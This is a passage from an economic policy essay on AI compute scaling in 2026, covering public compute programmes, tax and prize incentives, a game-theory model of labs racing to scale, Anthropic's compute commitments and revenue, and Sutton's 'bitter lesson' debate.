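| US research resource, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years |
| OpenAI's computing power | about $50 billion in 2026 |
| SpaceX's two planned AI campuses | more than $74 billion |

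The SpaceX figure comes from *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026), and both campuses still need public approval. Even so, the annual cost of the American research resource would have been less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI has committed for 2026.

Public computing power could still be enough to train a strong model. At the per-chip speed used earlier for training runs, 100,000 chips running for 100 days provide about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took to train. A large gigafactory would therefore have enough hardware for one such run, but its users would also need Anthropic's methods and the computing power for many experiments beforehand.

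Open Future argues that building gigafactories ahead of demand steers European AI towards methods that need such large sites. The programme's rules also let big non-European cloud companies become major customers, although the programme is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on them. The EU's 19 existing AI factories, which offer free support to small companies, may be better suited to developers of small specialised models. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the gigafactories should also focus on smaller companies, so their effect on the direction of research depends heavily on who gets the computing time.

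### Other ways to steer

**Publicly funded models.** In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters. Its training text covered more than 1,000 languages, far more than most customers would pay for. Training took around 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what GPT-4 used, so it was unlikely to match the most capable models. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million in 2025 to the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models and publishes their data and methods. Researchers can use such models to study how training works, which they can't do when a company releases only the weights.

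A government can try to steer development by promising to buy something that doesn't exist yet. From 2009, donors offered $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, and more than 150 million children later received them. But companies had nearly finished developing suitable vaccines when the scheme began, so it is better evidence that guaranteed sales increase production than that they redirect research.

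Buyers' preferences can also influence research without a special fund. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that car makers innovated more in clean technology where customers cared more about the environment, particularly where competition was strong. Greater concern and stronger competition together had the same effect as a 40 per cent rise in fuel prices. Hospitals and schools might have a similar influence if they insisted on models that reliably estimate their own uncertainty, as long as several companies wanted their business.

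A prize lets a funder specify a result and leave the method open. DARPA offered nearly $30 million for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the 2025 final, the teams found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. The prize produced working defensive tools for a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends, although the teams relied on large commercial models. Prizes are less useful for open-ended research, where nobody can define success in advance.

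Korinek points out that governments often tax labour more heavily than any other input, which encourages companies to replace workers. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent, and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Narrowing that gap would favour tools that complement workers, without requiring officials to judge each product.

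A tax on the old technology has a strong effect in the formula because it also shifts customers to the new one. If ε is 3, a 20 per cent tax raises the relative reward for the new method by 73 per cent, while a 20 per cent research subsidy raises it by 20 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues still recommend combining a tax with a research subsidy for energy, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would cost users too much in the meantime.

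A tax in one country can also drive the activity abroad. In 2024 Korinek favoured slowing AI progress slightly but said that foreign competitors would push ahead, according to Markus' Academy. Subsidies have an advantage here, because if publicly funded researchers published a better method, companies in other countries would have their own reasons to adopt it.

Korinek suggests that applicants for public research money should assess how their work would affect different groups of workers. Funders could also ask applicants to publish data or run tests on small computers. These conditions cost governments little, but they don't affect the leading companies, which don't need the grants.

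### Would a slowdown make steering easier?

The clearest benefit of a slowdown would be more time. The EU opened its call in July 2026, planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected them to start work within another 18 months. Over those two years, the frontier's effective compute would grow about 200-fold at the rates in the convergence model. If frontier spending stopped growing, it would grow about 15-fold, and a public data centre would be much less out of date when it opened. Regulators would also have longer to learn which uses cause harm.

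But a slowdown could weaken the political case for public computing power, much of which rests on the fear of falling behind America and China. If the best models stopped improving, finance ministers might reasonably ask why they should hurry. The gigafactory plan also depends on private investors for two-thirds of its budget, so it could fail in the kind of collapse that would make computing power cheap. A government with money could then rent surplus chips for far less than it had planned to pay, but it would have to act while other budgets were shrinking.

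Efficiency would be a natural aim for research in a slowdown, but improving it doesn't determine how people use the gains. The switch to graphics processors made neural networks far cheaper to train, but as Varoquaux and colleagues point out, developers then trained later models on many more of these processors for much longer. Higher fuel prices had a similar side effect in that they also encouraged carmakers to improve combustion engines. Funders who want better medical tools or safer AI therefore have to pay for them directly, because a cheaper training method will help every other use as well.

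Waiting for a slowdown would be risky too. In the know-how example, each year of delay made the old approach harder to displace. A government probably can't turn the leading companies away from scaling in 2026, but it can sustain university research on other approaches at modest cost. If returns to scaling later fell, companies would have alternatives to adopt.

### Would governments choose badly?

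Governments have backed the wrong technology before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, which spent roughly $400 million over a decade on parallel computers for logic programming. Ordinary processors soon caught up, and few customers wanted the project's machines. Officials usually know less about a technology than the people developing it, and they may keep a failing project going to avoid admitting a mistake.

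However, public and charitable money also supported neural networks when they were unfashionable. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, years before companies took much interest. The programme cost far less than the Japanese project and let the researchers choose their own methods.

Many small grants also protect a funder against its own bad judgement. If 20 projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. This approach suits research on algorithms better than the development of new kinds of chip, which costs too much for small grants.

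The danger that public money will serve the largest companies is harder to deal with. These companies have the most lobbyists and are often the only organisations that can carry out a very large contract. Gioino (2026) reports that Joseph Stiglitz wants governments to steer AI but doubts that American politics will allow it, warning that "economic inequality can be reinforced into political inequality". According to Constantin, the AI100 panel found that the public has had little say in how AI is built. The gigafactory rules on foreign cloud companies suggest how a programme can end up relying on the businesses it was meant to counterbalance.

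Korinek and Stiglitz would reply that tax rules and public research budgets already influence what companies develop, so doing nothing isn't neutral. That is true, but it doesn't show that a new programme would do better. Governments could reduce the risk by capping the share of public computing time that any one company can use, publishing the results of funded research, and setting terms that are difficult to change later. There is some evidence that terms which are hard to change help. Fuel prices had their strongest effect on car patents in countries with French-style civil law, possibly because companies there expected the rules to last and had less scope to lobby against them.

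## Why might companies keep pursuing scale even if it returned less?

Public funders can support other methods, but companies decide where most of the money for AI goes. They might keep spending it on scale well after the returns had fallen, because each company has to consider what happens if a rival trains a larger model and it doesn't. Long contracts for chips and power, governments, and the hope that AI will soon do its own research also encourage companies to keep scaling.

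Progress is speeding up as of December 2026, so no company has had to choose whether to keep spending or cut back in a general slowdown. OpenAI came closest to facing that choice. Its pretraining loss hardly improved between early 2023 and early 2026, but its annual spending on compute kept growing and reached roughly $17 billion in 2025.

### When a small lead is worth a large outlay

In some markets, a seller who is slightly better than the rest earns vastly more. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that this happens when customers find a worse product a poor substitute even at a lower price, and when one seller can serve many customers cheaply. For example, a recording by the best violinist costs no more to copy than anyone else's.

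AI developers can serve customers fairly cheaply once they have trained a model. According to the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, customers paid the company $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and serving them took $2.4 billion of computing power (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A shortage of chips limits how many customers a leading developer can serve, which leaves the rest to its rivals.

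Whether customers will accept a worse model depends on the job. Customers who compete directly with other users, such as share traders, are the least likely to accept one.

Anthropic's customers are free to leave. About 80 per cent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. Its growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them.

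That would be a large penalty for a brief loss of rank, but Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal lull and problems with the data retention rules for Anthropic's Fable models. Growth also had to slow at some point, because 144 per cent a quarter would multiply revenue 35-fold in a year. The episode is therefore only suggestive evidence that customers follow the best model.

Falling returns needn't shrink the reward for being ahead. Fogelson and colleagues argue that capability, measured on its natural scale, rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. A company that uses twice as much compute as its rival would then have the same lead in points at any level of spending. That lead would cost an extra $1 billion if the rival spends $1 billion and an extra $100 billion if the rival spends $100 billion, so each extra dollar would add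 a hundredth as much to the lead.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two equal companies each earn $20 billion a year. Each can spend $5 billion on a larger model, which will bring in $2 billion from new customers. If only one company trains the larger model, it also takes $10 billion of business from the other. A company's yearly profit then depends on both decisions:

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
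|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Company spends | $27 billion | $17 billion |

The two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Spending leaves each one $7 billion better off whatever the other does, so both spend and each earns $17 billion, although each would have earned $20 billion if both had held back.

Let g be the profit from new customers, P the profit taken from a rival that holds back, and c the cost of the larger model. A company gains by spending if g + P is greater than c. The two companies together lose by spending if g is less than c. The dilemma therefore exists only when c lies between g and g + P. With c at $5 billion, changing the other two numbers gives very different results (profits in billions of dollars):

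| Situation | g | P | Each earns if both hold back | Each earns if both spend | One earns by spending alone | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling works well | 8 | 10 | 20 | 23 | 33 | Both spend and gain |
| Returns fall, but customers still follow the leader | 2 | 10 | 20 | 17 | 27 | Both spend and lose |
| Returns fall, and a lead wins few customers | 2 | 2 | 20 | 17 | 19 | Both hold back |

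Companies face a dilemma only when returns fall, because while scaling works well, the larger models pay for themselves. With g at $2 billion, restraint becomes stable only once P drops below $3 billion, the part of the cost that new customers don't cover. A plateau on tests with a maximum score might bring P down that far, but one in which the leader could still complete noticeably longer tasks might not.

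The companies are more likely to hold back if they face this choice every year. Suppose each holds back until the other spends, then spends every year after that. A company that spends first gains $7 billion in the first year and loses $3 billion in every later year. This leaves it worse off if it values a dollar next year at more than 70 cents today, as most companies would. If the rival takes two years to notice, the threshold rises to about 84 cents.

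Secrecy is a serious obstacle to an informal truce on scaling, because rivals usually learn about a training run only when its developer releases the model. The loss curves that Pachocki and Kaplan published would help if companies kept them up to date, since each could see sooner that another had moved ahead. Each company must also be able to retaliate if a rival breaks the truce, which it couldn't do if a year's lead let the rival pull away for good. With five companies instead of two, any one of the five could end the truce. Even a formal agreement to slow down would have to deal with these problems.

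### Contracts that have to be paid

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future commitments, most of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives a breakdown, in which some of the categories overlap:

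| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion |
| Due later, nearly all by 2045 | $447.9 billion |
| Part of the total with termination rights or conditions still to meet | $213.8 billion |
| Estimated further payments, outside the total | $150–175 billion |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next 12 months. The payments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, roughly one and a half times that revenue. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come from customers.

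Anthropic had reasons to accept this mismatch. Compute rented at short notice currently costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts, and Anthropic mainly blames these short-notice rentals for its third-quarter operating loss. Suppliers also want some assurance before they build, and Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business.

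Those suppliers have also made large commitments. In early 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to spend about $200 billion on data centres and other capital projects that year. Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion, and Meta, which builds mainly for its own use, planned $115–135 billion. Once a data centre is built, its owner will cut prices rather than leave the chips idle.

#### Which costs should affect a decision?

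Economists advise companies to ignore sunk costs, so the $5 billion that a company spent on last year's model is no reason to train another one. A contract for next year's compute can have a similar effect to money already spent. Some of Anthropic's contracts are "take-or-pay", so the company may owe the money even if it doesn't use the chips.

Suppose a training run needs compute that costs $4 billion and would bring in $2.5 billion. Whether the run makes sense depends on what the company has already signed:

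| The company's position | Cost of going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It hasn't bought the compute | $4 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| It has to pay anyway and has no other use for the chips | None | Gains $2.5 billion |
| It has to pay anyway but could earn $3 billion by serving customers with the chips | $3 billion of lost sales | Loses $0.5 billion |

A company with a take-or-pay contract must pay for compute whether or not it uses it, so it might go ahead with a training run that it would never have bought compute for. Its decision would depend on what else it could do with the chips. In 2026 demand for chips exceeds supply, so large training runs compete with paying customers. If demand weakened in a slowdown, more chips would be idle, and using them for training would mean giving up less revenue, though training would also be less useful. Long contracts could therefore keep large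 training runs going for years after companies had stopped wanting new capacity.

Managers sometimes let sunk costs influence their decisions, and their investors may not let them change course easily. Anthropic says in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The company's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter came mostly from an accounting charge of $21.9 billion, which it had to record mainly because investors now value it more highly. Investors who value a company that highly expect a great deal of growth. A company about to sell shares would find it awkward to announce that larger models were no longer worth training, even if its own researchers thought so.

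### Moving the money to another kind of scaling

A company that no longer expects much from larger pretraining runs can use the same compute for something else. OpenAI did this between 2023 and late 2025, when its pretraining stalled. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all its progress in that period to later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. A company that stopped buying chips because of the stall would have missed both the reasoning models and the recovery of pretraining in 2026.

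Suppose a lab has $10 billion of compute to split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If doubling the spending on either adds five points to a capability index, the best split is $5 billion each. If the gain from doubling pretraining then drops to 2.5 points, the lab should put $3.3 billion into pretraining and $6.7 billion into reinforcement learning. The lab still uses all the compute because it has already contracted for it.

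A laboratory that could choose its total spending, and had originally spent up to the point where the last dollar earned a dollar back, would instead cut pretraining to $2.5 billion and leave reinforcement learning at $5 billion. Its total would fall by a quarter. So weaker returns in one kind of scaling don't by themselves justify spending more on another, and the total stays up because of contracts and competition.

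If pretraining returns less, companies can still improve their models considerably by scaling up later training and letting models reason for longer. Ivanov estimates that if developers had to stop reducing pretraining loss, progress would continue at about half its speed or faster, assuming that results from open-weight models also apply to the leading closed ones. A natural plateau in loss should have a similar effect. Ivanov is unsure that the open-weight results do apply to closed models, especially if later training and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve. Both also have diminishing returns, so progress might eventually fall below half speed.

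Reinforcement learning also requires developers to build environments, which are artificial tasks with some way of grading the result. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of them and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Building good environments takes skilled people as well as chips, so extra compute may be hard to use well at first.

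Experiments can use even more compute than training does. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, four times what it spent on serving customers. That would have paid for about 80 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at the earlier estimate of $120 million each. Most of its 2026 models took less compute than one such run. Anthropic is pursuing scale mostly in the total compute it uses for research, and much less in the size of any one training run.

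Falling returns are harder to see from outside when a company spreads its compute over experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and teams of agents, because it can move some of that compute from a disappointing use to a promising one. If a company instead trained one enormous model a year and the model disappointed, everyone would know. Lorica points out that laboratories held back by a limit on pretraining could use the time to look for better ways to train.

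### The hope that AI will do the research

The most ambitious reason to keep buying compute is that AI might take over AI research. A company could accept poor returns on this year's models if they helped it build a system that improves itself. Anthropic calls the last step in this process "closing the loop". Mowshowitz considers this the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop.

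Evidence that AI speeds up research is growing. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of advances in deep learning could come as early as 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. However, the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because agents can write a lot of code that nobody needs.

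OpenAI's figures give a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose all of a researcher's work consisted of such tasks, and the ones that agents completed took the researcher no time. At a success rate of 23 per cent, research would go 1.3 times as fast, and at 46 per cent it would go 1.85 times as fast. But if half of each project consisted of waiting for experiments to run, a 46 per cent success rate would make research only 1.3 times as fast. More chips would shorten the wait but more agents would hardly help, so automating the rest of the work gives a company another reason to buy compute.

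虎嗅网 also reports METR's estimate that the capability of Anthropic's models is growing at 1.9 times its historical rate. AI's contribution to research is one of several possible explanations.

The financial argument is that a small increase in the chance of a very large payoff can justify the spending. Suppose being the first company to automate AI research is worth $2 trillion, and another $50 billion of compute raises a company's chance of being first by five percentage points. The expected gain is $100 billion, twice the cost. If the compute raises the chance by only one point, the expected gain is $20 billion, and the spending isn't worth it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a company that wants to keep spending can always assume the higher one.

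Automated research might also bring smaller gains than its supporters hope, because discoveries tend to get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Automated researchers would have to multiply or improve faster than their problems got harder. They might well, since a company can copy a program far more easily than it can train a scientist. But if multiplying or improving them depends on compute, a compute slowdown would also hold back the automated research that was supposed to overcome it.

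### Rivalry between states

Governments have their own reasons to want the best models. An intelligence agency that has to defend its networks against another country's AI needs more than a cheap model that passes an ordinary test. It wants to be ahead, or at least not behind, so a small difference in capability can matter even when ordinary customers hardly notice.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. Research on frontier models gives some support to such policies. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold between the first and last periods they studied. They think countries, like companies, are unlikely to keep a lead without superior access to compute. Their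 conclusion may apply less to progress made after their data end.

In the two-company game, government support can restart a race that had ended. Both companies hold back when a larger model costs $5 billion but brings in only $2 billion from new customers and $2 billion from the rival. If a government pays half the cost for each company that trains one, spending alone raises a company's profit from $20 billion to $21.5 billion. Its rival would then earn $18 billion by holding back and $19.5 billion by spending too, so both train the larger model. Taxpayers cover half the cost, even though new customers bring in less than the models cost.

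States have sometimes escaped such races. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they and two other powers limited their total tonnage of battleships, which were easy to count and hard to hide. But the treaty didn't limit the number of smaller cruisers, and the navies soon competed to build those. Compute clusters are also large and visible, but an agreement to limit them could likewise push competition towards better algorithms, which are much harder to monitor.

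Nobody has measured how much of the companies' spending is due to national rivalry. In the United States, private investors provide nearly all the money, and they would presumably still want a profit if the rivalry ended. Companies also have an interest in telling governments that a foreign rival is close behind, because it helps them get permits and contracts and avoid regulation. Rivalry probably has its largest effect on policy, by making governments reluctant to restrain their own companies.

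### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers expect scale to win in the long run because it usually has. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin.

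"The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Rich Sutton, uses chess as one of its examples. Researchers spent years trying to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching an enormous number of positions. The same thing later happened in Go, speech recognition and image recognition. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but eventually holds back progress. He calls the lesson bitter because people in the field keep having to relearn it.

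An investor who believes this will see a slowdown as temporary. The companies that kept buying chips in late 2024, when reports spread that pretraining had hit a wall, now have the best models. Their success strengthens the belief, but it also makes a real plateau harder to recognise, because every earlier warning turned out to be wrong or premature.

People often cite Sutton's essay for more than it supports. Its argument rests on the falling price of computation, which gives every researcher far more of it over time. This implies that researchers should choose methods that can use cheap computation when it arrives, but not that a company should multiply its spending to get the computation early. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the main reason for the pattern Sutton describes would disappear.

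Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, people designed image-recognition networks and built into them the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also objected to the amount of data and energy required, and noted that Moore's law was slowing. The small-scale tests by Patel and Han, in which most of the gains came from better public data, fit Brooks's point about ingenuity fairly well, since people put a lot of work into choosing and filtering that data.

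Sutton himself doubts that large language models are the right example of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they depend heavily on human knowledge, in the form of text, and that systems that learn from their own experience might eventually overtake them. So someone can fully accept the bitter lesson and still expect other methods to surpass today's models. A funder who took the lesson seriously would support any general method that improves with compute, including ones nobody has scaled up yet.

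### What would stop the spending?

The pressure to spend would weaken if revenue stopped growing along with compute. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show strong growth with some signs of strain:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
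| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, with the increase falling from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Even so, revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier. The operating loss overstates the strain because it includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The adjusted margin, which excludes those charges and pay in shares, is a better measure, and it fell largely because of expensive short-term compute.

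Price cuts caused only a small part of the fall in revenue growth. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced the increase in revenue by about $600 million. That is roughly five percentage points of quarterly growth, out of a fall of nearly 100 points. Total spending on OpenRouter grew several-fold in 2026 even as prices fell.

A real price war would be much harder to survive without cutting research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $4.2 billion more than it spent on computing for research and serving customers. If it had charged half as much and customers hadn't used more, its revenue would have been about $4 billion less than those computing costs, which don't include staff. Halving research compute would have saved $4.9 billion. Research is by far the largest computing cost that a company in trouble could cut, to the extent its contracts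 allowed.

Cheaper rivals could either encourage a company to improve its product or discourage it from doing so. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that British companies innovated most when competition was moderate. A company with close rivals has a reason to improve its product to get ahead of them, but if they copy every improvement immediately, it makes no profit to pay for the work.

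The two-company game shows the same pattern. Suppose developers of cheap open models can match any model that isn't at the frontier. The two companies would then earn only $10 billion each if both held back, but still $17 billion each if both spent and stayed ahead of the open models. They would no longer have reason to regret the race, since they would be worse off without it. But if followers needed only a few weeks to catch up, a new model might never earn back its $5 billion cost, and neither company would train one. With open models three to seven months behind on most measures, the leaders probably still have more reason to speed up than to give up.

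More expensive capital would affect some kinds of spending more than others. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion for chips that last five years. Repaying the loan in equal instalments costs about $23 billion a year at an interest rate of 5 per cent and $28 billion at 12 per cent. The difference is noticeable, but most of the yearly cost is the chips themselves, because they wear out or become obsolete so quickly. Higher rates reduce the value of distant profits much more. A profit of $1 trillion in ten years is worth $614 billion today at 5 per cent but only $322 billion at 12 per cent. Higher rates would therefore discourage spending most when it depends on the hope of automated research, unless investors expected that research to pay off within a few years.

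Anthropic could keep scaling for some time even if investors turned cautious. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of commitments at the rate due over the next 12 months. A company that had privately lost faith in scale would probably go on using the compute it had to pay for. Its change of mind would show up earlier in the contracts it could still get out of, such as those behind some of Anthropic's $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments.
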